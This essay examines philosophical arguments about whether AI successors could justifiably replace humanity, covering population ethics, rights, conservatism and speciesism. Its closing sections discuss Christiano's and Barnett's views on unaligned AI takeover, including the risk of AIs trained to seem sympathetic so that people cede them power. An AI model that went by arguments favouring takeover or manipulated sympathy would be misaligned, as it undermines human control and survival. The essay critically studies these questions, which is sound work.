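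He also argues that killing to prevent something bad is generally less objectionable than killing to create something good. His examples include putting down an injured animal and shooting someone who is about to commit murder. The argument is a weak defence of negative utilitarianism, because the animal benefits from its death and the attacker is responsible for the danger, and neither is true of most people a negative utilitarian would kill. But it is a strong point against replacement, whose victims don't benefit and aren't threatening anyone, and whose purpose is only to add happiness.

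Someone can accept the conclusion without contradiction, but they would have to be more confident in the theory that we should maximise total welfare than in the judgement that it is wrong to kill everyone in a paradise for a slight gain.

### Eight billion deaths for one extra unit each

In a hypothetical case, 8 billion people each have 40 units of welfare ahead of them. Someone painlessly kills them all and replaces them with 8 billion new beings, who will each have 41. Later generations will be the same either way.

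On the total view, the killing replaces 320 billion units of welfare with 328 billion, a gain of 8 billion. If we count only existing people, it is a loss of 320 billion. The two views agree on the facts of the example but disagree about whether to count the new beings' 328 billion units.

The total view supports the killing only if the new beings could not exist otherwise. If there were room for both groups, letting everyone live would produce 648 billion units, and the killing would reduce that total by 320 billion. Anyone who argues for the killing on the total view therefore has to show both that the successors would be happier and that the killing is necessary.

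*Population Ethics* surveys several other views that might avoid the total view's verdict. One is the average view, which judges outcomes by their average welfare. Its result depends on which welfare we count. If we count only future welfare, the average rises from 40 to 41, so the killing is an improvement. If we count whole lives, and the people killed had already enjoyed 40 units each, their lives end up worth 40 instead of 80. With the new beings at 41, the average falls from 80 to 40.5, so the killing makes things much worse. But if the new beings had 200 each, the average would rise from 80 to 120, and the killing would again be an improvement.

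If we judge outcomes by the average lifetime happiness of everyone who ever lived, then whether it is good to have a child today depends, strangely, partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

Critical-level views still use a total, but make it harder for new lives to add to it. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga define a neutral life as one that is no better or worse for the person living it than a life without any experiences, and they set its value at zero. Adding a life improves the outcome only if the life's value exceeds a separate critical level, which is usually above zero. If the critical level is 5, each new being with 41 units adds only 36. The replacements then add 288 billion units while the deaths still subtract 320 billion, for a net loss of 32 billion.

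A critical level only raises the number of new beings needed to justify the killing. Nine billion would add 324 billion, which is enough to make the killing an improvement. When the successors could outnumber us by a factor of 10²⁸, a critical level protects us only if it is so high that their lives fall below it. At a level that high, most ordinary human births would also count as making the world worse.

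### Happy lives and miserable lives

Most people believe it is wrong to create a child who will be utterly miserable, but they don't believe we have a duty to create a child who will be happy. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. If creating happy lives is not a gain, the main argument for killing and replacing us disappears.

The asymmetry is difficult to defend. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, examines the intuition behind half of it, that creating people is neutral unless it benefits those already alive. Suppose you can have no child, a child with a life worth 10, or the same child with a life worth 50. If neutral means equally good, having no child is exactly as good as having the child at either 10 or 50. Having the child at 10 would then be exactly as good as having the child at 50, but the child is better off at 50.

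One solution is to say that having a child makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good. We could then say that the child should have 50 rather than 10, without saying that you should have the child. But some outcomes would then have no ranking relative to each other, even when we know everything about them.

A view that counts only existing people explains why we have no duty to create the happy child, but not why it is wrong to create the miserable one, who also does not exist yet. Singer and McMahan both reject the view partly for this reason. The debit view explains both judgments, since a miserable child's debits are never cancelled, but it has the problems McMahan describes.

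We could count miserable lives against an outcome and give happy ones no weight. In the earlier invented example, only the successor's 20 per cent chance of a future worth minus 1 would then count, so its expected value would fall from 1.3 to minus 0.2. But the human path's 0.8 would disappear too, since it came from future people. Any long human future will also contain some miserable lives, so people who adopt this view to save humanity from replacement may have to conclude that the best outcome is for everyone to stop having children and for humanity to die out with no successor.

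*Eigenism*, which gives weight only to well-being that is connected to others, adds that whoever decides about the future should act as a trustee for the existing community. But it also says that individuals carry the most moral weight for the community when they contribute something irreplaceable. This seems a poor basis for protecting a lonely person with no unusual talents, whose death would be just as wrong as anyone else's.

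*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes a proof by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that any complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six troubling conclusions. The total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Average and critical-level views can lead to the Sadistic Conclusion that adding a few people in torment can be better than adding many whose lives are worth living. For example, if the critical level is 5, adding 1,000 people with lives worth 1 counts as minus 4,000, while adding ten people with lives worth minus 50 counts as minus 550.

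The proof means that one ugly implication is not enough to reject a view. We have to compare the view's problems with those of the alternatives, and the proof does not make them all equally bad. The proof also concerns only which outcomes are better, and that may not settle what anyone is allowed to do.

### Rights against being killed

You can agree that a world of 41s is better than a world of 40s and still think it is wrong to kill anyone to bring it about. Most people believe that a doctor must not kill a healthy patient to give her organs to five others who will die without them. Beings who don't exist yet have less at stake than those five, because they will miss nothing if we never create them. It is therefore hard to see how their welfare could justify a killing when saving five lives could not.

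McMahan defends a view of this kind in two stages. First, he gives more weight to an existing person's interest in living than to the reason for creating someone new. The strength of that interest depends on how good the person's future would be and how closely their memories, plans and character connect them to it. An adult normally has a much stronger interest than a newborn baby or a simple animal. But enough new lives could still outweigh one person's interest, however strong, as in the example of the 101 people. So, second, he adds a constraint against killing anyone who has done nothing to make themselves liable to be killed.

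He thinks extreme conditions could override this constraint, but that they are unlikely ever to arise in practice. An advocate of replacement will say that Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives create such conditions. If a benefit a million times the harm is enough to override the constraint, a gain of about 10²⁸ lives for each person killed is easily enough.

A defender of rights could answer that only some kinds of benefit can override the constraint. Perhaps we may kill one innocent person to stop a plague that would kill millions, because those millions already have lives to lose. Possible beings have no such claim on us, and 10³⁸ of them have no more of a claim than one. This blocks the argument from large numbers. But if the same restriction applied to every right, it would be wrong to break one unwilling person's finger even to bring about a trillion wonderful lives. It seems more plausible to let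 such benefits override minor rights but never the right to life, though we would then have to decide which of the rights in between they can override.

McMahan's account has another awkward consequence. He thinks moral status depends on mental capacities and comes in degrees, and that the constraint is stronger for beings with higher status. This lets him say that some animals are replaceable and people are not. But if status keeps rising with mental capacity, a superintelligent successor could be as far above us in status as we are above pigs, and our right to life might look weak beside its own. He could say status stops rising once a being is a person, but he would need a reason for that limit. One possible reason is that a person can already understand what it means to lose a future, and the existence of a more intelligent being does not make that loss less real for the person.

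Anyone who believes in rights must sometimes refuse to bring about what they agree is the better outcome. If the right to life is absolute, they must refuse to kill one person even when doing so would save everyone else. If it is not absolute, they have to say when it can be overridden, and any exact limit will look arbitrary.

### The same gain without any killing

In a variant of the example, nobody dies early. The 8 billion people still get their 40 units each but have fewer children. As a result, 8 billion human lives that would have been worth 40 units each never begin, and 8 billion successors with lives worth 41 units each exist instead.

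| View | Killing 8 billion people | 8 billion fewer human births |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Gain of 8 billion | Gain of 8 billion |
| Only existing people count | Loss of 320 billion | No change |
| Critical level of 5 | Loss of 32 billion | Gain of 8 billion |
| Right not to be killed | Wrong | No objection |

The total view gives the same answer in both columns. Many people will count that against it, since the first case involves the largest massacre in history and the second only a low birth rate. Utilitarians can reply that the example ignores fear, grief and the danger of letting anyone have that much power. Those are good reasons to avoid the killing, but they don't explain why it would be wrong if it were instant and unexpected.

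The objections to killing mostly disappear in the second case, because nobody loses a future or dies with their desire to live unfulfilled. The human children who never exist have no complaint, because there is nobody to make one. Knutsson's cases do not apply either, since he deliberately focuses on killing and not on peacefully giving up welfare.

Some objections remain, because unwanted childlessness and a lack of care in old age would still make some people worse off. The successors gain only one unit each, so if existing people lost an average of 2 units, total welfare would fall by 8 billion units and the plan would be unjustified even on the total view. If the successors were much happier, however, a loss of 2 units would hardly matter on that view.

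A government that forced people to have fewer children would still violate their rights, but if people freely chose to have fewer, it is hard to see whose rights that would violate. Doubts about whether the successors would be conscious and happy would also remain, and they would be more serious if no humans were left to correct a mistake.

Someone might still object to replacing humanity even if everyone had chosen it freely, the successors were certain to flourish, and the last humans died old and content. They would need a reason, such as the value of humanity itself, that does not depend on the welfare or rights of the people who lived through the replacement.

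## Asking whether a better substitute can make up for losing humanity

Many people would find even the most peaceful end to humanity terrible. Death alone can't explain this. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, so it seems to matter that others will outlive them.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) calls theories "further-loss views" if they hold that extinction is bad for some reason beyond the way it happens. Successors could make up for the further loss if it is only a loss of happy lives, but not if humanity's end would also destroy something that no successor can supply, however happy it is. Philosophers have proposed several things that might be irreplaceable in this way.

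### Keeping what already has value

Suppose a developer offers to knock down a village's leaky 700-year-old church and build a warmer, lovelier one. The villagers should accept if they care only about having a beautiful building. But if they care about this particular church, they have a reason to refuse, even if they agree that the new one would be better.

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. We can value a church, for example, as the particular thing it is, or because of its relation to us, such as our having got married there. Neither reason depends only on how much value the church contains. Cohen also suggests, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given.

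If humanity is valuable, Cohen's bias gives us a reason not to trade it for a better species. Shiller's case for replacement leaves this out because it compares only how good the lives would be. Some critics of successionism make a similar point by imagining someone who wants to replace a forest with greener trees made of plastic. Their opponents answer that plastic trees are obviously worse, but that a forest with taller trees, more wildlife and no mosquitoes would be better. That is true, and most people would be happy to have such a forest somewhere, but many would still refuse to cut down an ancient one to make room for it.

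It is hard to say how strong this reason is. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, describes his bias as non-absolute. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes an earlier version of the essay in which Cohen tells readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour the bias. The bias could easily stop us from replacing 8 billion lives worth 40 with 8 billion worth 41, but it doesn't settle whether to replace them if the new lives would be a thousand times better.

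Consequentialists can also accept much of Cohen's point. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) notes that they can count a thing's historical significance as a source of its value. The old church may then be worth more than the new one, and a newly built species would lack our long history. But consequentialists would still weigh that history against other goods, so a large enough gain could outweigh it.

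Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains the bias by our psychology. We become attached to things that are part of our lives, and losing them hurts, so we have a reason to favour them over things nobody is attached to. This is a good reason to save the church while the villagers love it. But the reason seems to last only as long as the attachment does, so it can't explain what would be missing once the last person who cared about humanity had died. It could even become a reason to protect the successors, if people grew fond of them.

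### What the last generation would lose

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live a long and normal life, but that a catastrophe will kill everyone else thirty days after you die. Scheffler thinks that knowing this would devastate you and make many of your projects pointless. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* gives the example of someone who spends their life looking for a cure for cancer. Finding one would mean much less if nobody would be around to need it.

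Part of the horror might come from the deaths of our children and friends, so Scheffler adds a case in which everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He expects despair here too. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that humanity's survival matters more to us than our own, in a specific sense. He grants that people are terrified of dying, but thinks humanity's imminent end would be a greater threat to our ability to see other things as worth doing.

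This is awkward for Shiller, who thinks the last humans could live in relative comfort. If much of their work came to seem pointless, they would lose something important even in a peaceful replacement, so someone who counts only existing people would have a reason to object.

We don't know how large the loss would be, because there has never been a last generation to study. Danaher admits that the argument is unlikely to move readers who don't share Scheffler's reactions. Much of what people enjoy, such as dinner with friends or a game of football, doesn't seem to depend on there being future generations. Scheffler's case is strongest for people whose work is mainly for those who come later.

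According to Danaher, the philosopher Mark Johnston objects that Scheffler turns life into a Ponzi scheme. On Scheffler's view, each generation needs another to come after it and give its life meaning, even though everyone knows there will eventually be a last generation. Danaher doubts that the troubles of some distant generation could undermine the value of all the lives before it. He seems right, since a cure that saves people for a thousand years is worth finding even if humanity ends in a million.

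The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2002 that, from an impersonal and timeless point of view, it is hard to say why humanity should go extinct later rather than sooner, because there will be a last generation whenever it ends. He thinks an early end is worse only from the point of view of a particular generation with its own concerns. Another philosopher, Toby Handfield, similarly thinks the main reasons to prolong our species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects impartial reasons eventually to favour a quicker end, which could leave our descendants with a tragic choice.

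If Lenman is right, an early extinction isn't necessarily a loss from an impersonal point of view. But every generation could have the same reason as ours to avoid being the last, so there might never be a good time for humanity to end.

### Whether machines could continue our projects

In Scheffler's cases, nobody comes after the last humans. Danaher thinks artificial successors could do for us what later humans do now. He uses "collective afterlife" to mean the human-like lives that continue after we die. His argument goes roughly as follows.

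1. A collective afterlife helps to give our own lives meaning.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to preserve what gives our lives meaning.
3. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological children to secure a collective afterlife of the right kind.
4. Therefore, we have reason to create artificial offspring.

Shiller wants to create artificial minds because their lives would be better than ours, while Danaher wants to create them because doing so would make our lives more meaningful. Danaher imagines beings that perceive the world much as we do and care about similar things, but are less fragile. They wouldn't need air or water and could survive long journeys through space, so they could carry on our science and art after the Earth became uninhabitable. Creating them would also avoid the unequal burden that pregnancy places on women.

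Danaher changes Scheffler's first case to show that we would care about the future of artificial successors. In his version, the next generation is entirely artificial, and a disaster such as a global computer virus destroys it thirty days after you die. He thinks this would cause similar despair. Perhaps it would, but we would also be upset to learn that a virus was about to kill every dog on Earth, even though dogs don't continue our projects. A better test would follow Scheffler's infertility case, with androids who live out their lives in peace and build no more androids. It is much less obvious that this would trouble us.

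Machines could also take over some projects more easily than others. Danaher says that seeking knowledge, making art and relieving suffering don't seem to require a biological body. A mathematician might be content to leave an unfinished proof to a machine, but a cancer researcher couldn't leave an unfinished cure to machines that had replaced humanity, because there would be no cancer patients left to treat. Someone who had spent forty years keeping a village school open couldn't hand over that work either.

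Danaher says we could have both human and artificial children, so he does not argue that we should stop having human ones. He also says artificial offspring should have abilities within or slightly beyond the normal human range, because offspring drastically different from us might not care about our projects. This limit matters because the successors that promise the largest gains are usually far more capable than we are. Even in the optimistic story Scott Alexander tells in *Should The Future Be Human?*, the successors' art may make no more sense to us than *Ulysses* would to a caveman. As successors surpass us further, their achievements may have less to do with anything we were trying to do.

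### The final value of humanity

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he defends, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He finds this value in capacities such as complex language, rational thought, moral sensitivity, art, science and a sense of history.

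Frick argues that we can cherish and protect something without wanting more of it, as someone can care deeply about the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting to build another. The final value of humanity therefore gives us a reason to keep humanity going and flourishing, but no reason to fill space with as many people as possible. For anyone who accepts only this reason, Bostrom's appeal to 10³⁸ lives is much less persuasive.

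Elizabeth Finneron-Burns replies in *‘Humanity’* that humans, unlike the Sphinx, die. She compares humanity to a forest, which survives only if new trees grow as the old ones fall. Caring about the forest therefore commits us to having more trees, though not more forests. If final value belongs to individual humans, we could respect it and still let humanity die out, but Frick told her he does not intend this conclusion. If it belongs to humanity as a whole, we need to know what humanity is.

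Finneron-Burns uses several cases to show that humanity is more than a collection of living humans. In one, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. In another, a catastrophe leaves only one man and one woman, who can never rebuild the population. *Homo sapiens* would still exist in both cases, but most of what people value about humanity would be gone. This suggests that our capacities are what matter, and machines might have those too. Bostrom and Ord would count suitable artificial minds as part of humanity.

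Frick thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost if each generation of humans started from scratch, unaware that anyone had lived before them. But if connection to the past matters this much, machines that knew our history and built on our work might preserve more of humanity than those humans would.

Finneron-Burns avoids this conclusion by defining humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Human bodies can matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if they don't matter from a cosmic point of view. On her account, the survival of intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction. That seems too strong. If an asteroid were certain to kill us all next year, most of us would surely rather leave behind a happy, curious civilisation of machines than nothing. We could want this and still refuse to make way for the machines if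 there were no asteroid.

### The charge of speciesism

Larry Page accused Elon Musk of preferring human bodies because they are ours. *Science and Speciesism* quotes Singer's 1975 definition of speciesism as a prejudice or bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species. Singer's *All Animals Are Equal* (1974) begins with the Black liberation movement's demand for an end to prejudice, which became a model for other oppressed groups.

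The charge is powerful when applied to machines. Suppose a machine composes music, loves its friends and is afraid of dying. If it really has these feelings, they are as real as ours. Skin colour doesn't affect how much a burn hurts, so it is no excuse for ignoring the burn. Being made of silicon is no excuse either, if a machine can feel pain. To say that the machine matters less because it isn't one of us is to use an argument that people have used to justify slavery.

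*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) describes a thought experiment by Julian Savulescu, whose principle of procreative beneficence Shiller extended to machines. In it, we discover that half of the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered to learn this about a neighbour we had known for twenty years. Savulescu concludes that we value the characteristics that make someone a person, such as consciousness and rationality, and not their species. He adds that we disconnect the feeding tubes of some people in a persistent vegetative state, although they are still human.

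But this is an argument for giving human and machine interests equal weight, not for replacing humans with machines. Someone who thinks a Belgian's pain matters as much as a Dane's has no reason to want Belgians to replace Danes.

Savulescu can move from equality to replacement only if he also claims that moral status rises with mental ability. According to Grau, Savulescu wavers about his own position but accepts this claim at one point. On that view, smarter people have a stronger right to live, and we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line". This ranks everyone by intelligence, which is odd for an argument that begins by condemning another hierarchy.

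### The human prejudice

In "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams defends giving special consideration to human beings because they are human. He thinks this is justified because humans matter more *to us*, not because they matter to the universe. Nothing matters to the universe, he thinks, because it has no point of view. So when the AI researcher in New York said that he was okay with human extinction "on the cosmic level", he was appealing to a point of view that Williams thinks does not exist.

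Williams's critics say we should care about consciousness or rationality instead of species. Williams asks why we should choose those properties. If the answer is that they matter to us, he replies that being human matters to us too. If the answer is that they are simply better, he suspects that his critics still imagine a universe that favors them.

Savulescu answers that pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care about it, and that this requires no cosmic order. This is hard to deny when you think of someone in agony whom nobody cares about. But as Grau notes, if some reasons don't depend on what we care about, humans might also have such a reason to care about humanity. Savulescu would still have to show that they don't.

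Williams also sees a difference between favouring humans and racism. Racists have usually either discriminated without giving any reason or offered bad ones, such as false claims about intelligence. People who favour humans openly give "it's a human being" as their reason and don't support it with another. Savulescu replies that racists could use race in the same way, and he is right that this would not excuse them. Williams admits that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite the difference.

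Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than us and conclude that the universe would improve if they removed our prejudices or removed us. He doubts that people who reject the human prejudice could justify resisting them. He answers that we can be loyal to our species, much as an ethnic group can defend its culture against a stronger group that wants to absorb it. He knows that such loyalties have often led to lies and violence.

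Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find removing us to be the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if it really were the only way, he thinks we should side with what is right and not with our tribe. Savulescu says that we could resist out of self-interest, even against our moral duty. Grau objects that this doesn't answer Williams, who wanted to know whether resistance could be morally justified. Singer's answer is more consistent, but it requires people to help with their own destruction, and many will take that as a reason to doubt the theory behind it.

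Grau has a good reply to the case of the silicon neighbours. He uses "human" in the ordinary sense of a kind we belong to, not a genetic code, and he thinks the neighbours would clearly still count. But if what we share with our neighbours matters more than what they are made of, machines that grew up among us might one day count as human too. Loyalty to humanity would then exclude successors who were strangers to us, but perhaps not such machines.

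### Favouring our own

Some opponents of successionism defend their preference for humanity by comparing it to a parent's love, rather than by arguing that humans are better than any possible machine. A mother can refuse to swap her son for a kinder, cleverer boy without claiming that her son is objectively more important or expecting other parents to prefer him to their own children. She can also recognise that they have the same reason to keep theirs.

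One reply is that a preference isn't justified just because it's natural, since evolution also gave us a strong desire to hurt our enemies, which we try to resist. That is true, but we resist revenge because it does harm, whereas loving your own children usually doesn't. Favouritism that goes too far is a better comparison. A father may spend his money on his daughter's education even when another child needs it more, but he may not steal the other child's school fees.

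The same limits would apply to machines. If everyone may favour their own kind, so may artificial minds. An unlimited right to do so would let the strongest group take everything, so partiality protects humanity only if some rule also limits what each side may do to the other.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander imagines that scientists detect a fleet of aliens, more advanced than us and presumably conscious, coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Larry Page would want us to fight, and says it would be strange to call this speciesist. He notes that we don't usually call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out.

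Alexander thinks the rights to life, liberty and property override questions about who is superior. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that didn't want to replace us by force. His appeal to rights is a convincing answer to the fleet, but it gives no reason to object if humans freely choose to have no more children. Anyone who still thought humanity should continue would need another reason, such as Cohen's bias or their own attachment to humanity.

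People who are partial to humanity can also accept a great deal of change. Our distant ancestors were not human, and few people regret that their descendants became us. Each generation raised the next and could recognise it as its own. Some people who reject successionism would accept a similar future, in which humans gradually become something very different and each generation endorses the next step. They object to strangers taking humanity's place, even if the strangers are as happy and capable as those descendants would have been. Calling machines our children doesn't settle whether they are more like descendants or strangers.

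### What people say when asked

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports studies of how people judge extinction, with about 2,500 participants in total. In one study, 183 Americans rated whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. Their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. Yet 78 per cent said that human extinction would be bad. Many people seem to object to extinction without being sure that extra happy lives improve the world.

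The main experiments adapted Parfit's comparison between peace and two wars. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked only those people which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or that between 80 per cent and everyone dying. Anyone who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

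In the British control group, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking, and 50 of those 213 (23 per cent) found extinction uniquely bad. Other groups saw versions that replaced the humans with zebras, made people sterile instead of killing them, or reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In the utopia version, humanity went on to a very long and happy future unless everyone died. The percentages in the table are shares of those who gave the expected ranking.

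| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, UK | Found extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Utopia if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the long-term future, but care about it when reminded of it. The pattern was similar in both countries, although the American result for sterility was not statistically different from the control. In a small group of people devoted to reducing existential risk, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad even when the question did not mention utopia. Because the researchers had recruited them for that commitment, this shows that the question detects a real difference in outlook, but not which outlook is correct.

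The sterility version resembles Scheffler's infertility case. If the end of all human births would be as devastating as he predicts, we might expect most people to find it uniquely bad, but only 47 per cent of the British group and 29 per cent of the American group did. This is weak evidence against his prediction, because judging a short description is very different from living in a world with no children, and because sterility for 80 per cent of people would be a disaster too.

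The utopia result is also hard to interpret. Participants in this version read that survivors would have a wonderful future and that extinction would mean the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture. The control version didn't mention this loss. Some participants may have changed their answer because of the lost happiness, and others because of the lost culture.

We can't tell from either answer whether participants would accept a successor to humanity. Machines might provide the happiness and preserve the culture, but no version of the experiment mentioned them. A future study could add an outcome in which everyone dies and a happy artificial civilisation keeps our libraries. If people still found the loss of humans uniquely bad, that would suggest they value something beyond happiness and culture.

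Caviola, one of the three researchers, has also studied speciesism. He notes that we value dogs more than pigs, and our own species most of all. In experiments with Jim Everett and Nadira Faber, he found that people who were more speciesist also tended to be more racist and sexist. This gives some support to Singer's comparison, but two attitudes can go together without being equally wrong. The experiments were also about animals, which most people think are less intelligent than humans, and nobody had to choose between humanity and a more intelligent successor.

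## Judging a change of values rather than of minds

Humanity could survive for a million years, with nobody killed and enough children born, and still end up with values that everyone alive today would hate. The arguments against killing would not apply to such a change, and neither would most of the arguments against extinction. Artificial successors raise the same worry, since they could be happy and still use the universe in ways we find pointless or cruel. We have to use some set of values to judge whether such a change is good or bad, and people will disagree about which to use.

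### Three verdicts on abolition

We can judge new values by the values people hold now, by the new values themselves, or by what people now would endorse after reflecting with better information, more time and an honest effort to be consistent. We may judge the same change differently depending on which standard we use.

In 1833 Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire. The law freed about 800,000 people, promised their owners £20 million in compensation, and gave the freed people nothing. A Bristol merchant with money in slave ships in 1750 would have judged such a law by his own values and called it a disaster that ruins honest traders. The politicians who passed it considered it a triumph by their values, compensation included. If the merchant had spent a week below deck on one of his own ships, and then asked himself what he would want if he were the one in chains,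 he might have endorsed abolition too, but he might also have asked why the money went to the owners.

Judging a change by the values people already hold would have ruled out abolition and many other moral improvements. Judging it by the new values is worse, because almost any set of values looks good by its own standards. An AI that cared only about paperclips would approve of a universe full of them. Judging by what people would conclude on reflection avoids both problems, but nobody can observe what a person would have concluded from thinking they never did. We can't know whether the merchant would have changed his mind during his week at sea or only found better excuses.

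It also matters whose values count as the present ones. Enslaved people in 1750 knew what was wrong with slavery without needing a period of reflection.

### Sympathy and the keys

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs we could be glad to see take over. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, an essay that a human author wrote with help from GPT-4, highlights a distinction in his post between moral patients and morally desirable AIs. An AI is a moral patient if it can suffer in ways that call for our concern, and morally desirable if its preferences would lead it to do things we value. Neither guarantees the other, so an AI's capacity to suffer is not in itself a reason to let it take over, just as caring about a drunk friend's feelings is not a reason to let him drive.

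Christiano worries that compassionate people will go from arguing that we should care about the welfare of AIs to arguing that we should be happy with whatever AIs choose to do. Companies will be able to train AIs to seem sympathetic, which makes that shift more dangerous. An AI with the motives of a soft drinks company might be better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who objected to giving it power would look like a monster. Christiano admits that the opposite mistake is also possible, because people have often been terrible to creatures that deserved better.

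He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor has to be worth at least 0.9. His rough guess was that unaligned AIs pursuing their own ends would recover about 25 per cent of the value we lose by failing to align them, though he thought more reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. Matthew Barnett suggests that an AI takeover may be roughly neutral on the total view, which implies a figure near 100 per cent.

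Christiano bases part of his case for some unaligned AIs on the golden rule. He wants to help people who can never repay him because he would want their help in their position, and he feels similarly about aliens. We may be in a similar position with unaligned AI. We hold all the power because we got here first, and if we use it to block every mind unlike ours, we might go extinct or build something that nobody would be happy with. A good citizen of the cosmos might prefer to hand control to a strange mind.

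Christiano finds this extremely compelling only if the AI is drawn from the same range of possible civilisations as we are, and he accepts that real AIs would differ. The AI also differs from aliens on a distant planet in that it does not exist yet, so the golden rule gives us a much weaker reason to create it than to treat it decently once it exists.

### The simulated civilisation

To show that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, Christiano describes a deliberately impractical way to make one:

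1. Simulate an Earth and wait, restarting if necessary, until evolution produces a civilisation.
2. Stop when it is slightly less advanced than ours.
3. Show its members the real world and hand them the keys.

These people would run on computers and think perhaps a thousand times faster than we do, so they would soon overtake us. If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own world and receive one from whoever had simulated it. Christiano thinks this exchange would be much better than every civilisation running a 10 per cent risk of extinction.

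The obvious flaw is that selfish civilisations would keep their own world and accept someone else's as well. Christiano proposes testing the simulated people first and releasing them only if they would make the same offer to others. If one civilisation in ten passes, we need about ten simulations. We also have a selfish reason to take part, because we might be in a simulation ourselves and our kindness might get us out. He notes that this depends on how well the simulators can read intentions, since a civilisation might act nicely only until its release.

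One commenter pointed out that the test has to cover more than one handover. A civilisation that would give its world to anybody is no safer than a random one, so we would need to know whether it would check its own successor, and whether that successor would check the next. The commenter thought predicting this could be about as hard as aligning an AI. Christiano replied that anyone who could rerun evolution could also watch how these people behaved under many conditions, and could recruit some of them to explain the rest.

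He calls the idea crazy and never meant it as a plan. It still makes it plausible that a mind could be a good successor even if no engineer gave it our goals. But the simulated people would have evolved, lived in societies and passed a test of their generosity. An AI that a company trained to complete office work would have done none of this, so we can't trust it for the same reasons.

Another commenter split good successors into two kinds. A directly good successor does things we value with our part of the universe. An indirectly good one may do nothing we value here, but our willingness to hand over control to it makes aligned minds more likely to gain control somewhere else. Christiano leaned slightly towards caring more about the indirect kind. Indirect goodness matters only if our choice is linked to the choices of distant strangers who reason as we do, so someone who doubts that link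 should ask only whether a successor would be directly good.

### Whether a good successor is just one that agrees with us

Several readers thought Christiano had overcomplicated a simple question. They argued that if we would trust the simulated civilisation, it is because we expect its values to be roughly like ours. A civilisation with such values, in their view, is aligned in every sense that matters, whether the values came from an engineer or from evolution.

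Some of this dispute is about the meaning of "aligned". Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. His definition includes an AI that buys you apples because it wrongly thinks you like them, but not an AI with admirable goals of its own. Even allowing for this, the readers have a good point that nobody can call a successor good without using some values, and that those values will be our own.

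But a successor doesn't have to want what we want. You may find fishing dull and still be glad that your neighbour enjoys it. One commenter proposed a test for cases that go further than this, which is whether you could imagine wanting the same thing if only inessential facts about you changed. You could easily have loved fishing if you had grown up beside a lake, but it is much harder to imagine a similar change leading you to devote your life to paperclips. The commenter admitted that he did not know which facts are essential, and we can't use the test to settle hard cases until someone does.

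### Value as a by-product

Barnett's case for unaligned AIs does not require us to share their goals, because on the total view even a paperclip-maker's satisfaction would count. But Christiano thinks that if we don't value what an AI wants, any such value would probably be small, because it would be a side effect that nobody was trying to produce.

The commenter who told Barnett that a few thoughtful people could create a great deal of value had the same doubt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that minds doing ordinary work produce 1 unit of welfare per unit of power, and minds designed to have wonderful lives produce 1,000. For each unit of power, a civilisation that spends 99 per cent on work and 1 per cent on wonderful lives gets 0.99 units of welfare from the work and 10 from the lives. We then need to know whether any of a successor's members would spend power on wonderful lives.

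Barnett replied that selfish pleasure counts as much as pleasure that someone else provides out of kindness, so an AI could create enormous value by giving itself intensely good experiences. That is true on the total view, but it assumes that the AI wants good experiences. The commenter thought current training was more likely to produce AIs that want certain things to happen in the world.

A further commenter offered a small model. Imagine a million possible values, of which humans hold 1,000, including yours. If humans keep control and give each of their values equal weight, yours gets one part in 1,000. Now let an AI draw its own set of *S* values at random. The chance that yours is among them is *S* in a million, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/*S*. Its expected weight is:

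(*S* / 1,000,000) × (1 / *S*) = 1 / 1,000,000

You do a thousand times worse by letting the AI draw again, whatever your values are and however many it draws.

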